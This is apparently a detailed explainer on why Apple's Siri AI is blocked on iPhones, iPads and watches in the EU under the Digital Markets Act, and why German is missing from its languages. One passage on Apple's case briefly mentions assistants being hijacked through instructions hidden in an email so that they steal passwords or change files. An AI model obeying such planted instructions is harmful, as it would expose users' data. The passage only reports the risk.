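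Siri AI seems to follow the same rule. On 13 September, the day before the public release, *Siri AI in der EU* (2026), a post on the German site iPhoneBlog, reported that Siri AI appeared on iPhones in the EU when the user signed in with a US App Store account. Being in the EU therefore did not by itself trigger the block. There is less evidence about EU accounts outside the EU. During the summer, a tester with an EU account who lived in Russia joined the waiting list, though that doesn't prove Siri AI would have worked.

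| Country of the Apple Account | iPhone is in the EU | iPhone is outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| An EU country | Siri AI is unavailable | Siri AI probably works |
| A country where Apple offers Siri AI on the iPhone | Siri AI worked in September | Siri AI works |

An American visiting Munich should therefore still have Siri AI. Apple also promises in general terms that Apple Intelligence will keep working when people travel. A Munich resident with a German account would probably gain Siri AI on a trip to New York, if the iPhone was set to a supported language, and lose it after returning home. The 2024 rule didn't specify how long someone had to be away.

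Opening a US account is not a practical way around the block. *Siri AI in der EU* reports that app updates from the German store could still be installed, but various subscriptions and one-off purchases were missing. It calls the result a glorified test run and describes going back to other AI tools. Apple could also block this workaround at any time, since its usage terms allow it to disable features without notice.

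The account country also caused problems on Vision Pro, where Apple does allow Siri AI in the EU. *No Siri AI in visionOS 27 with a non-US Apple ID*, a report on Apple's developer forum, describes users with French accounts who didn't get Siri AI during testing, even with their headsets set to English. This contradicted Apple's stated policy, so it was probably a fault or a limit of the test release.

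### Which devices Apple blocks in the EU

The restriction covers the 27 EU member states, which Apple lists by name in its June notice. Switzerland is not among them. The table assumes an EU account and a device that meets the other conditions.

| Device in the EU | Siri AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Blocked | Apple's dispute with the European Commission over the DMA |
| iPad | Blocked | The same dispute |
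| Apple Watch | Blocked | It needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI |
| Mac | Allowed | The DMA's gatekeeper duties don't cover it in the same way |
| Vision Pro | Allowed | As for the Mac |

9to5Mac's *The new Siri won’t be available on iPhones in the EU* (2026) explains the exception for the Mac and Vision Pro. Having Siri AI on a Mac doesn't unlock it on the same person's iPhone.

Apple also isn't selling HomeView, its new screen for controlling a smart home, in the EU because Siri AI is unavailable on iPhones there, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026).

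### Why early reports said the Apple Watch would work

Some reports from June listed the Apple Watch among the devices that would get Siri AI in the EU. IT Brief Australia's *Apple expands intelligence across apps & Siri revamp* (9 June 2026) named it alongside the Mac and Vision Pro, apparently following the first version of Apple's announcement.

Apple corrected this within hours. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) listed the watch among the excluded devices at 03:10 UTC on 9 June (the evening of 8 June in California). Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (2026) added the watch in an update later on 9 June.

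Lung reports in *Apple delays Siri AI for iPhone users in EU* that an Apple spokesperson gave the watch's dependence on a paired iPhone as the reason. Nothing suggests that Apple's negotiations with the Commission changed that evening, so this was almost certainly a correction to the announcement rather than a new restriction. Apple's release now has the corrected wording but is still dated 8 June, which makes the early reports look like journalists' mistakes.

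### Daily limits and paid iCloud+ plans

Even on a device that meets every condition, Siri AI can stop working for part of the day. Apple limits the use of features that rely on its servers, including Siri AI, photo editing, Image Playground and the cloud models in its Shortcuts automation app. Apple's page about the limits gives no numbers. The limits vary with the feature, the complexity of the request and the demand on the system, so users can't work out how many requests they have left.

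When a user reaches a limit, the feature becomes unavailable or loses some functions until the limit resets. Other features keep working. Apple may also slow down or suspend access for what it considers unreasonable use, such as automated requests.

In its requirements for Apple Intelligence, Apple describes the limits as already in force, but on its page about the limits it says it will introduce them "in the future". Testers of iOS 27.3 have already reached their limits.

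Subscribers to iCloud+, Apple's paid storage service, can get a higher allowance. In June Apple promised this for "most" iCloud+ plans, and MacRumors' *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27* (2026) inferred that the cheapest plan, at $0.99 a month, might not qualify. iOS 27.3 requires a plan with at least 200 gigabytes, which excludes the $0.99 plan because it has only 50.

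The size of the increase is less clear. On 9 September Apple confirmed that it would offer more access for a fee but gave no price, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* (2026). iClarified's *Apple Confirms Siri AI Will Have Daily Usage Limits* (2026) reported that Apple had also not explained how the allowance would differ between plans. Apple does give figures for AI summaries of home camera video, which have a separate allowance. The 2-terabyte plan covers one camera, the 6-terabyte plan two and the 12-terabyte plan five.

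### What still works in German

A device set to German keeps a large part of Apple Intelligence. Apple's feature list includes the following without excluding German:

- **Writing and mail:** Writing Tools, which rewrite and proofread text, plus summaries of messages and notifications, and suggested replies in Mail
- **Translation:** text messages, phone and FaceTime calls, and conversations through some AirPods connected to an iPhone
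- **Pictures:** the new photo-editing tools, searching photos by description, Image Playground and Genmoji
- **Everyday tasks:** organising Safari tabs, and creating calendar events, reminders or shortcuts from a description
- **Questions to ChatGPT:** the optional link to OpenAI's chatbot, where that service is available

Apple names German as a supported language for the translation features. It lists no language restriction for most of the other features, but that doesn't guarantee they work in German. Apple has removed the English-only label from Call Context.

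Suggestions in Mail and personalised replies in Messages still work only in English. Workout Buddy, a spoken exercise coach, is also limited to English, except for a newer version that works in Spanish too.

### Cases from Munich, Zurich and the United States

These cases assume an adult with a recent enough device, the 27.2 update and an Apple Account from the country where they live.

| Device and place | Language of device and Siri | Siri AI | What prevents it |
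|---|---|---|---|
| Mac in Munich | German | No | Language |
| Mac in Munich | English or French | Yes | |
| iPhone in Munich | English | No | EU block |
| iPhone in Zurich | German | No | Language |
| iPhone in Zurich | French | Yes | |
| iPhone in the United States | German | No | Language |

A Mac in Munich set to German has the older Siri and the features listed above, except translation through AirPods, which needs an iPhone. Apple's English guide for new Mac users opens with Siri AI, while the Swedish guide opens with Writing Tools because Swedish, like German, lacks Siri AI.

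The user can get Siri AI by switching both the Mac and Siri to English or French. English also adds the English-only suggestions in Mail. With either language, the Mac's menus are no longer in German, and the user has to speak to Siri in the new language. The other Apple Intelligence features remain available in that language.

Switching an iPhone in Munich from German to English doesn't make Siri AI available, because the EU block applies in every language. The user gains the English-only features in Mail and Messages but still has the older Siri. They also lack the Siri app, Siri mode in the camera and the expanded version of Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera or screen shows. A German speaker who doesn't need the Mail and Messages features can leave the iPhone in German and keep the features listed above.

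Switzerland is outside the EU, so only the language prevents an iPhone in Zurich from running Siri AI. In German, it has the older Siri and nearly the same features as an iPhone in Munich. Two possible exceptions are summaries of voicemail and of transcribed recordings in Notes, which Apple lists only for German as used in Germany.

After a switch to French, Siri AI should work on the iPhone and on a compatible Apple Watch paired with it. The other features remain available in French, but those two summaries may still be missing because Apple lists them for French in France and Canada, not in Switzerland. Switching to Italian, another of Switzerland's official languages, wouldn't help because Siri AI doesn't support it either.

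In the United States, where Apple released Siri AI in September, an iPhone set to German still has the older Siri and the German features described above. Switching the iPhone and Siri to English is enough to get Siri AI. Unlike in Munich, the user doesn't need a Mac, and a paired Apple Watch gets Siri AI too.

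## Why Siri AI is blocked on iPhones and iPads in the EU

Apple decided not to release Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU, though no regulator has banned it. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), if Apple lets Siri AI use an iPhone's system functions, it must let other companies' assistants use them too. Apple says it can't yet do this safely. The European Commission, which enforces the law, says Apple asked for an 18-month exemption instead of finding a way to comply.

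### How the DMA came to cover the iPhone

The DMA's special duties apply only to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) lists ten kinds of service that can lead to a designation, including operating systems, web browsers and virtual assistants. The company must have a significant impact on the EU market and an entrenched position, and its service must be an important route by which businesses reach customers. The law presumes all this if the company passes three thresholds:

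- **Size:** EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. The company must also offer the service in at least three member states.
- **Reach:** at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.
- **Duration:** enough users of both kinds in each of the last three financial years.

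The Commission doesn't decide every case by these numbers. It designated iPadOS in April 2024 even though the iPad had too few users to meet the threshold. In November 2025, Apple reported that Apple Ads and Apple Maps met the thresholds but argued that neither was an important gateway, and the Commission agreed in *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026).

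The duties apply only to the services named in each designation decision. For Apple, these are the App Store, iOS, Safari and iPadOS, according to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*. A company has six months to comply after the Commission designates a service. The Commission designated iOS in September 2023, so Apple has had these duties on the iPhone since March 2024, three months before it first showed a more personal Siri.

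The duty in dispute applies because iOS is on the list and Siri AI uses its functions. It makes little difference that Siri itself isn't listed, although virtual assistants are one of the ten kinds of service.

### What Article 6(7) requires

The dispute is about Article 6(7), the DMA's interoperability rule for operating systems. It applies to Siri AI in four steps:

1. iOS is an operating system on Apple's list.
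2. Siri AI is an Apple service that uses features controlled by iOS, such as searching the user's messages or acting inside another app.
3. Apple must therefore give other providers effective access to the same features, free of charge.
4. Apple may limit this access to protect the integrity of the system, but only with measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate", and it has to justify them.

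If Siri AI can find a hotel confirmation in a user's mail and add the dates to a calendar, someone in Paris who prefers ChatGPT should be able to use it for the same task.

How much access Apple must give rivals depends on what its own service can do. If Siri AI could read messages but not make purchases, Apple wouldn't have to let rivals make purchases. The article sets no waiting period, so Apple is right that it would owe rivals access as soon as it released Siri AI.

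### The 2025 decisions and the penalties

Article 6(7) doesn't list the features a company has to open, but the Commission can specify them in a specification decision. It adopted two such decisions for Apple in March 2025.

One decision covers nine iOS features used mainly by connected devices. It requires Apple to make non-Apple headphones and smartwatches easier to pair with an iPhone, and to let other companies' watches show notifications with pictures and reply to them. It also makes alternatives possible to AirDrop and AirPlay, Apple's systems for sharing files and sending video to a television. The other decision requires Apple to handle developers' requests for access with better documentation, a predictable timetable and a way to resolve disputes.

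Neither decision specifies which iPhone functions Apple must open to AI assistants, so Apple and the Commission are still arguing about a general rule.

A specification decision carries no fine because it isn't a finding that the company broke the law. If the Commission finds an infringement, it can fine the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20 percent for a similar infringement within eight years. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover to enforce its decisions. For systematic infringements, it can order changes to the business and, as a last resort, the sale of parts of it.

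Apple's turnover was more than $400 billion in its 2025 financial year, so the 10 percent limit on fines would be over $40 billion. The Commission has so far stayed well below that limit. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million over App Store rules.

Apple would risk such penalties if it released Siri AI on the iPhone without opening equivalent access. It doesn't appear to risk any by withholding Siri AI, since the Commission says the release is Apple's decision.

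### Why the Mac and Vision Pro are exempt

macOS and visionOS are not on Apple's list, so Article 6(7) doesn't require Apple to open them to rival assistants. Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, puts this as the two systems not being gatekeepers. Strictly speaking, Apple is the gatekeeper, and its duties cover only the services that the Commission has named. The Commission could add macOS later if it found that the Mac had become an important gateway.

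Apple offers Siri AI on Macs in the EU, which suggests that privacy law alone doesn't explain the block on iPhones. A Mac can hold the same mail, messages and photos as an iPhone, and the EU's privacy law applies to both.

The Commission hasn't listed watchOS either, so the DMA affects the Apple Watch only indirectly, through its dependence on a paired iPhone.

### Apple's case

In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), published the day Apple announced Siri AI, the company accuses regulators of an "extreme interpretation" of the DMA that would give any virtual assistant direct access to private data and direct control of other apps. Apple says a rival assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases, open files and carry out actions in any app. Apple objects that the assistant could do so without the user continuing to see and control its actions.

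The main danger Apple describes is that someone could hijack an assistant, for example by hiding instructions in an email. Apple says researchers have shown that hijacked AI systems can steal passwords and photos, or permanently change files and account settings.

Rival assistants do pose a risk, but so does Siri AI, which also reads the user's email and acts in apps. Apple has more control over its own assistant, however. It can decide which work stays on the phone and send the rest to Private Cloud Compute, whereas a rival might send the user's messages to servers that Apple doesn't run.

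Apple says it offered the Commission software called Trusted System Agent, which would stand between an assistant and the iPhone and let rivals use the same features as Siri AI without direct access to the system. Bloomberg reported that the proposal would limit the data assistants could see. Under the proposal, Apple would have released Siri AI in the EU and introduced the software gradually over 18 months.

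Apple says the Commission rejected this plan and every other proposal Apple made over several months. Craig Federighi blamed the regulators' "refusal to engage constructively" for the lack of a release date. Later in June, Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, called the delay the DMA's "most serious negative outcome yet", according to a Euractiv report relayed in Gadget Hacks' *Siri AI Delay in the EU*.

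Apple doesn't explain in its notice how Trusted System Agent would decide what to pass on or which actions to allow. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the agent would protect users or how much it would limit rival assistants.

### The Commission's reply

The Commission answered the next day, 9 June. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" (BNN Bloomberg, *Apple failed to make its AI tool to comply to EU regulations*, 2026). He said Apple had been unable to develop a form of access that met the EU's essential privacy and security standards.

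Apple says the Commission wants third parties to have access without essential protections, while the Commission says Apple failed to produce a safe enough solution. In its Q&A, the Commission also says that third parties would need the user's consent for access.

Regnier called the 18-month plan a request for an exemption. "That's not an option," Regnier said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), because no other AI agent would have an equal chance with iPhone users in the meantime. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the Commission objected that Apple wanted to launch its own assistant before allowing effective competition.

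The two sides also disagree about how much they had talked. Apple refers to months of proposals, but Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes Regnier as confirming "a few contacts". A spokesperson told Neowin that Apple "did not develop proposals" for solutions that complied with the DMA (*EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU*, 2026).

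These statements are compatible if Apple made several proposals and the Commission considered none of them lawful. The Commission's Q&A doesn't mention Trusted System Agent by name, so it's unclear whether the Commission objected to the software itself or only to the 18 months in which rivals would have had less access than Siri AI.

### Could the Commission have granted 18 months?

The DMA allows the Commission to lift a duty in two situations. Under Article 9, it can suspend a duty if exceptional circumstances beyond the company's control mean that complying would endanger the economic viability of its business in the EU. Under Article 10, it can grant an exemption on grounds of public health or public security (European Commission, 2023).

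Neither article fits Siri AI well. Apple can do business in the EU without it, and the dangers Apple describes mostly concern individual users' data. Apple might argue that hijacked assistants threaten public security, but it doesn't do so in its notice. The Commission therefore has a strong case that it couldn't simply waive the duty.

The rules for messaging services in Article 7 support this reading. They give gatekeepers two years to open group chats to other services and four years to open voice and video calls, and they let the Commission extend some deadlines. The lawmakers therefore knew how to phase in an obligation, but Article 6(7) has no such provisions for operating systems.

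The Commission could still have helped set a timetable. Under Article 8, a company can ask the Commission whether the measures it plans would be effective, and the Commission can open proceedings in response or on its own initiative. The Commission then has six months to specify what the company must do, and the measures must be proportionate. Neither Apple's notice nor the Commission's Q&A mentions such a request for Siri AI. If the Commission had opened proceedings when the dispute became public in June, its decision would have been due in December.

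### What Google has to open on Android

The Commission used that procedure for Google in January 2026, when it opened proceedings to specify how rival AI services should get the same access to Android as Google's own, including Gemini. In April it proposed measures that would let a competing assistant send an email through the user's preferred app, order food or share a photo with friends. In its notice, Apple calls much the same abilities dangerous.

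Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, expected the Commission to make the measures binding in a final decision by 27 July. The Commission met the six-month deadline and gave Google until 2027 to comply, according to *Keeping the Gate*, Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis of the decision.

The decision gives some support to Apple's complaint about timing, because Google can offer Gemini in the meantime, much as Apple wanted to offer Siri AI while it gradually gave rivals access. But Gemini was already available when the proceedings began, and the Commission set Google's measures after consulting other companies, whereas Apple wanted to launch a new service under its own plan. If the 18 months had started with the English release in September 2026, rivals might not have had full access until March 2028.

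According to the analysis, the Commission has moved from prescribing APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another, to prescribing results. Checking whether an interface exists and works is fairly easy, but judging whether a rival assistant can achieve the same result takes more staff and discretion. The analysis questions whether the Commission can supervise Google effectively. A similar decision for the iPhone would give Apple a clearer task than Article 6(7) does, but might still leave room for disputes over compliance.

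### Does the law leave room for privacy and security?

Apple has a reasonable point about the wording of Article 6(7). The article's safeguard protects the "integrity" of the operating system, virtual assistant, hardware and software features, but doesn't mention privacy. The equivalent safeguard for messaging services in Article 7 covers integrity, security and privacy. A narrow reading of Article 6(7) would therefore give Apple less freedom to restrict an assistant that leaves iOS intact but misuses someone's photos.

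Apple's description of "nearly unlimited access" leaves out limits that would still apply. Under Article 8 of the Digital Markets Act, whatever Apple does to comply must also respect the EU's data protection and cybersecurity laws. A rival that received personal data would have to follow the data protection law too.

Apple could also set conditions that apply equally to all assistants, including Siri AI. For example, it could require them all to ask the user before making a purchase. Article 13 only forbids Apple from making consent more burdensome for rivals' services than for its own.

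The same test helps assess Trusted System Agent. If Siri AI and its rivals both had to go through it, Apple could more easily argue that they had equal access. If Siri AI had direct access to the user's data while rivals received only part of it, Apple would have to show that the difference was strictly necessary. Public descriptions suggest that the system was built for other companies' assistants, but leave unclear whether Siri AI would use it too.

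### Could Apple have launched with fewer functions?

Article 6(7) covers only the system features that Apple's own service uses, so Apple could have offered a version of Siri AI that used fewer of them. The table applies the article to Siri AI's main functions. Neither Apple nor the Commission has published such a breakdown, so the last column is an inference.

| Function | What it needs from the iPhone | Would rivals need new access? |
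|---|---|---|
| Answers from the web | An internet connection | Probably not, because chatbot apps already offer this |
| Saved conversations | An app and online storage | Probably not |
| Personal context | A searchable index of messages, mail and photos | Yes |
| Help with what is on the screen | A view of what other apps are showing | Yes |
| Actions in apps | Control of functions in other apps | Yes |

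Apple could therefore probably have released a limited Siri AI, although even that version might have raised questions about features such as starting an assistant with the side button. The limited version would have lacked most of what distinguishes Siri AI from an ordinary chatbot app. Apple doesn't discuss this option in its notice.

Oliver Schwuchow argues in mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) that Apple could have left out some extras, as Google does with Gemini, and calls Apple's reliance on the DMA a pretext. His legal argument is sound, since nothing in the DMA requires Apple to offer every function. But Apple's explanation could still be true, because the DMA can be the reason for withholding the full version even if Apple could have released a smaller one.

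Apple could also have opened equivalent access from the start. It has known the law's text since 2022, and its 18-month plan implies that it considers the work feasible. It is harder to judge whether Apple could have finished by September 2026, because it rebuilt Siri during those years and researchers are still finding new ways to attack AI assistants.

The Commission is therefore right that the DMA doesn't ban Siri AI and that it had little scope to grant the exemption it describes. Apple is also right that it couldn't lawfully launch the full version first and give rivals the same access later. The public evidence doesn't show whether a safe system for equal access was available in time.

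### Is Apple putting pressure on Brussels?

Several critics think Apple is using the delay to weaken the DMA. Nicolas (2026) wrote in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* on 9 June that the delay was less remarkable than Apple's unusually sharp press release, in which the company tried to shape the public account early and blame Brussels.

Mark Gurman of Bloomberg took a similar view in October, seeing the delay as a manoeuvre to put pressure on the Commission, according to *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026). Van Genabith goes further and calls it blackmail in the headline.

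In its submission to the first review of the DMA, Apple (2025) called for the EU to repeal the law and replace it with a more suitable one. If the DMA stayed, Apple wanted an independent European agency to enforce it instead of the Commission. Apple made this submission nearly nine months before it told customers in the EU that the DMA would deprive them of Siri AI.

An earlier case in the Commission's Q&A fits the critics' argument. In February 2024, Apple said it would remove web apps from the iPhone's Home Screen in the EU, citing the DMA and security concerns. It reversed the decision about two weeks later, after talks with the Commission, which says the DMA never required the removal.

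None of this shows that pressure is the main reason for the delay. The delay also hurts Apple, which has to sell iPhones in the EU without their most prominent new feature and can't sell HomeView there at all. Apple could have a genuine legal problem and still be using it to campaign against the law.

Schwuchow suggests instead that Siri AI probably wasn't finished and the EU was a convenient scapegoat. An unfinished product might explain a missing language, but it doesn't explain why an iPhone set to English has Siri AI in Zurich but not in Munich.

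Others criticize the law. In *The EU's DMA*, Markeviciute (2026) argues that the delay has turned a specialist debate into a consumer issue, and asks what measurable benefits the DMA brings. The Commission points to Mozilla, which reported that iPhone use of its Firefox browser roughly doubled in France and Germany after the DMA introduced a browser choice screen. That is evidence of more choice among browsers, but it doesn't show whether equal access for AI assistants will be worth the wait for Siri AI to iPhone owners.

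### The talks since June

The tone softened within three weeks. On 30 June, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, held a video call with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy (Stanciuc, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, 2026). The call was meant to explore ways to bring Siri AI to the EU (Europa Press, *Apple y la Comisión Europea mantienen un "intercambio constructivo"*, 2026). It produced no public agreement or timetable.

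Both sides kept to their positions over the summer. In its Q&A, which Lefebvre discussed in mid-August, the Commission still called an exemption unlawful and said it would keep discussing a "safe and compliant solution" with Apple.

When Apple introduced HomeView on 13 October, it added a sentence to the small print saying that it was working "constructively" with the EU to find a way forward (Schwuchow, 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*). In June Apple had accused the regulators of refusing to engage constructively. The change suggests that relations had improved, but the new sentence contained no details of what the two sides were discussing.

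In early November, mobiFlip reported that the outlook was "more optimistic" than Apple's small print suggested. The claim comes from Malte Kirchner, a German technology journalist, who said on the podcast *Apfelfunk* that he had heard it on the sidelines of an Apple event the week before. The report doesn't name the person who told him, so it's unclear whether they had direct knowledge of the talks.

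mobiFlip adds that an agreement over alternative app stores had apparently cleared the way. That is Schwuchow's interpretation, and neither Apple nor the Commission has publicly linked the two disputes. A month later there was still no news of a launch in the EU.

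## Why German is missing

Apple has given no reason for leaving German out of Siri AI, so every explanation in circulation is an inference by someone outside the company. In June Apple promised to "quickly expand support for more languages", and by the end of October it had named nine besides English, none of them German. Apple's own language lists can be used to test the explanations.

### What German-language outlets reported

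German speakers first learned on 9 September that their language was missing, when Apple named five others for October. That evening, mobiFlip's *Deutschland ist nicht dabei* (2026) said in its headline that Siri AI would come to the EU in October, but not to Germany. It counted French, Portuguese and Spanish as launches in three EU countries, but Apple had announced only languages, and iPhones in all three countries still have the older Siri. The article was right that German was missing, and it didn't expect Siri AI in Germany before 2027.

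On the day of the English release, van Genabith (2026) wrote in *iOS 27 ist da, doch die größte Neuheit fehlt bei uns* that the new Siri would at first be available neither in Germany nor in German. Van Genabith cited the DMA as Apple's reason for the absence from Germany and suspected that Apple simply didn't want to open its new AI system to competitors. The article gives no reason for the lack of German.

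Other coverage emphasised the EU. Heute's *Apple-KI* (2026), published in Austria on 5 October, said in its headline and summary that iPhone and iPad owners would have to keep waiting because talks with the EU were stalling. An Austrian reader could easily conclude that Siri AI would arrive in German once those talks were settled.

On 27 October, Nicolas reported on the German site ifun.de that German was not among the five new languages or the four due by the end of the year, and that Apple had given no date for it. He covered the EU restriction in a separate section. mobiFlip's *Deutsch ist nicht dabei* (2026), published the same morning, also noted that German was still missing, but then turned to the EU dispute, even though ending that dispute wouldn't add German to Siri AI.

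### The language gap and the EU block

The lack of German support affects every device in every country. The EU block applies only to iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches, whatever the language.

In Ireland, the EU block is the only obstacle. Most people there speak English, the first language Siri AI supported, but Apple says on its Irish site that Siri AI is "not initially available" on those three products in the EU. Switzerland is outside the EU, so its German speakers are affected only by the lack of German support.

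Both limits apply to iPhones in Germany. If Apple and the Commission settled their dispute now, iPhone owners there could use Siri AI in English or French but not in German. Adding German without a settlement would benefit Mac owners in Germany and iPhone owners in Switzerland, but iPhones in Germany would keep the older Siri.

### The six languages left over

On its support site, Apple lists 16 languages for Apple Intelligence. Ten of them are in Siri AI already or due by the end of the year. The other six are German, Italian, Dutch, Danish, Swedish and Simplified Chinese.

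All six languages have their main market in a place where Apple doesn't offer Siri AI on the iPhone. That place is the EU for five of them and mainland China for Simplified Chinese. In mainland China, the obstacle is Chinese regulation, not the DMA. The population figures below are rounded.

| Language | Main market | Largest market where Apple could offer it on iPhones |
|---|---|---|
| German | Germany and Austria, 93 million people | German-speaking Switzerland, between 5 and 6 million |
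| Italian | Italy, 59 million | Italian-speaking Switzerland, under 1 million |
| Dutch | The Netherlands and Flanders, 25 million | Suriname, under 1 million |
| Swedish | Sweden, 11 million | None of any size |
| Danish | Denmark, 6 million | Greenland and the Faroe Islands, about 100,000 |
| Simplified Chinese | Mainland China, 1.4 billion | Chinese speakers in Singapore and Malaysia, up to 10 million |

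The supported languages spoken in the EU have larger markets outside it. Brazil has about 20 times as many people as Portugal, and Mexico alone has more than twice as many as Spain. English-speaking markets outside the EU include the United States.

French fits this explanation less well. Canada has about 8 million native speakers and Switzerland about 2 million, compared with 68 million people in France. Many more people speak French in Africa, but fewer of them own a recent iPhone. Most French-speaking iPhone owners may therefore live in the EU, where Apple blocks Siri AI. Apple seems willing to add a language even when its main market is blocked, if enough of its speakers live elsewhere.

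The pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. If Apple had chosen six of the 15 non-English languages at random, the chance of getting exactly these six would have been about 1 in 5,000. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the pattern became visible only after Apple had published its choices, and someone looking for patterns can usually find one.

Apple Intelligence's expansion beyond English, which came in two large steps, provides a second test. On 31 March 2025, Apple added eight languages, including German (Apple, 2025). That September, it announced another eight as "coming soon", and 9to5Mac reported that they arrived with iOS 26.1 in November.

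| Added to Apple Intelligence | Released or promised for Siri AI | Left out of Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish | German, Italian, Simplified Chinese |
| November 2025 | Norwegian, Traditional Chinese, Turkish, Vietnamese | Danish, Dutch, Swedish |

The November group also included European Portuguese, since Apple had started with the Brazilian form.

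Apple is adding languages to Siri AI in the same order but has left out six. It released the five from the March group in October 2026 and plans to release the four from the November group by the end of the year. If Apple had followed that order without exceptions, German would have arrived in October, ahead of Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese.

The Scandinavian languages show the split especially clearly. Apple added Norwegian, Swedish and Danish to Apple Intelligence in the same update, but of the three it has promised Siri AI only in Norwegian, the one whose main market is outside the EU. Market size and linguistic difficulty don't explain that choice well, because Sweden has nearly twice as many people as Norway and the three languages are closely related.

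### Low priority while the main market is closed

One possible explanation is that Apple is postponing languages it can't yet offer on the iPhone to most of their speakers. Each language needs work on speech, voices and local testing, and Apple may prefer to start where it can launch on all its products.

Rechsteiner (2026) writes in *Siri AI lernt neue Sprachen*, an article on the Swiss site macprime, that many blame the EU dispute for the absence of German and Italian, without saying who. A reader of Nicolas's October article argued in the comments that German would come only after the EU block ended, because all the languages so far were also spoken outside the EU. Another reader replied that German is also spoken outside the EU.

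That reply points to the biggest weakness in the explanation. German-speaking Switzerland has about as many people as Norway, and Apple doesn't block Siri AI on iPhones there. If Norway's market justifies adding a language, the Swiss market should too. German support would also reach Mac owners in Germany and Austria immediately, so Apple could probably reach more people with German than with Norwegian, even with the EU block.

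Rechsteiner notes that German has about 25 times as many speakers as Norwegian. But most of those German speakers couldn't use Siri AI on their iPhones, so the Swiss and Mac markets are more useful for judging Apple's priorities than the total number of speakers.

Simplified Chinese is another difficulty for this explanation. Apple added it to Apple Intelligence in March 2025, when those features were still unavailable in mainland China, so Apple was then willing to support a language before the features could launch in its main market. Apple may have expected approval sooner than it came, or Siri AI may need more work per language than the earlier features did. Either would explain the change, but there is no direct evidence for either.

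The explanation is more plausible if Apple considers more than how many people it could reach today. Apple may want to introduce German on the iPhone in Germany, with a full advertising campaign, instead of starting with Macs and Switzerland. In March 2025, it released Apple Intelligence in German on the same day it brought Apple Intelligence to iPhones in the EU. But Apple also added French that day, and in 2026 it released Siri AI in French without waiting for the EU.

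Testing may be another reason. In its June notice about the DMA, Apple said that developers in the EU could not test or use the new Siri AI features for their apps on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches. Most developers of German-language apps presumably work in the EU, so fewer of their apps would be ready if Apple released German now. Apple would also receive fewer error reports from German-speaking iPhone users, because most of the reports would have to come from Switzerland. The EU restriction doesn't stop developers in Norway or Turkey from testing the features.

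Apple is less likely to be withholding German to put more pressure on Brussels. It has released French and Spanish, the main languages of two of the EU's largest countries, and both work on Macs there. If Apple were using languages as leverage, it would have had good reason to withhold those too.

### Unfinished German behind the EU dispute

Schwuchow's view that Siri AI wasn't finished and the EU was a scapegoat could also explain why German is missing. In the mobiFlip article of 2 November, Schwuchow noted that many languages were missing even from the beta, and suspected that Apple had always planned to release the finished version in the EU, including in German.

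German support may well be unfinished. Siri AI has gaps even in English, and Apple is adding languages in groups, so some had to come later. Apple hasn't included German in any test release, as one would expect whether the work is incomplete or Apple has finished it and is holding it back.

The idea that the EU dispute hides the problem is less convincing, because customers in Zurich or Chicago, where the DMA doesn't apply, can see that German is missing. Apple also hasn't blamed the dispute for the missing language. The October notice that Tsai reproduces covers the language plans and the EU restriction in separate passages and doesn't connect them.

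Schwuchow also doesn't explain why Apple would finish Norwegian before German. Apple may have assigned more people to Norwegian because Norwegian could launch on iPhones in Norway. In that case, German is unfinished because it has low priority, and the two explanations are compatible. They conflict only if Apple gave German the same priority as the other languages and missed its own target.

The beta label makes Apple somewhat less likely to miss the target. Apple has released every language so far as a beta, so German would only have to be about as good as French or Korean were in October.

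### Technical difficulty

The difficulty of supporting German is unlikely to be why it is missing. Apple Intelligence has supported German since March 2025, more than seven months longer than Norwegian, Turkish or Vietnamese.

German is also ahead of those three in features that involve speech. Apple's support site lists German, but not Norwegian, Turkish or Vietnamese, for live translation of phone and FaceTime calls and for voicemail summaries. To translate calls, Apple's software has to recognise and produce spoken German, so Apple already has much of the speech technology that a German Siri AI would need.

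Siri AI can already handle some German. *Siri AI auf dem Mac* (Nicolas, 2026) describes a test in late August on a Mac with the system and Siri set to English. Siri answered spoken and typed German questions in German, and Nicolas concluded that it could already cope with the language despite its English settings. In November, Rechsteiner reported from Switzerland that Siri AI understood typed German and had begun answering in German too.

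Rechsteiner mentions only typed requests, so there is less evidence for spoken German. The example Nicolas published, a question about the weather, doesn't show whether Siri AI can find the right email from a German description or move the right appointment. An assistant that chats fluently in German could still fail at these tasks.

Using German this way can also change Siri's language on other devices. When Nicolas switched Siri to English on the Mac, the iPhone on the same Apple Account switched too, even with Siri's iCloud syncing turned off. Siri on the iPhone was then no longer set up for German voice commands. The workaround is useful for trying out Siri AI but is a poor substitute for proper support.

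Difficulty also doesn't explain the whole list. It would have to delay German, Italian, Dutch, Danish and Swedish but not Norwegian, Turkish or Vietnamese. Danish pronunciation is notoriously hard for speech recognition, but that doesn't apply to Italian or Swedish. German could still have a specific problem, such as the range of accents between Hamburg and Zurich, but then the other four EU languages would need separate explanations.

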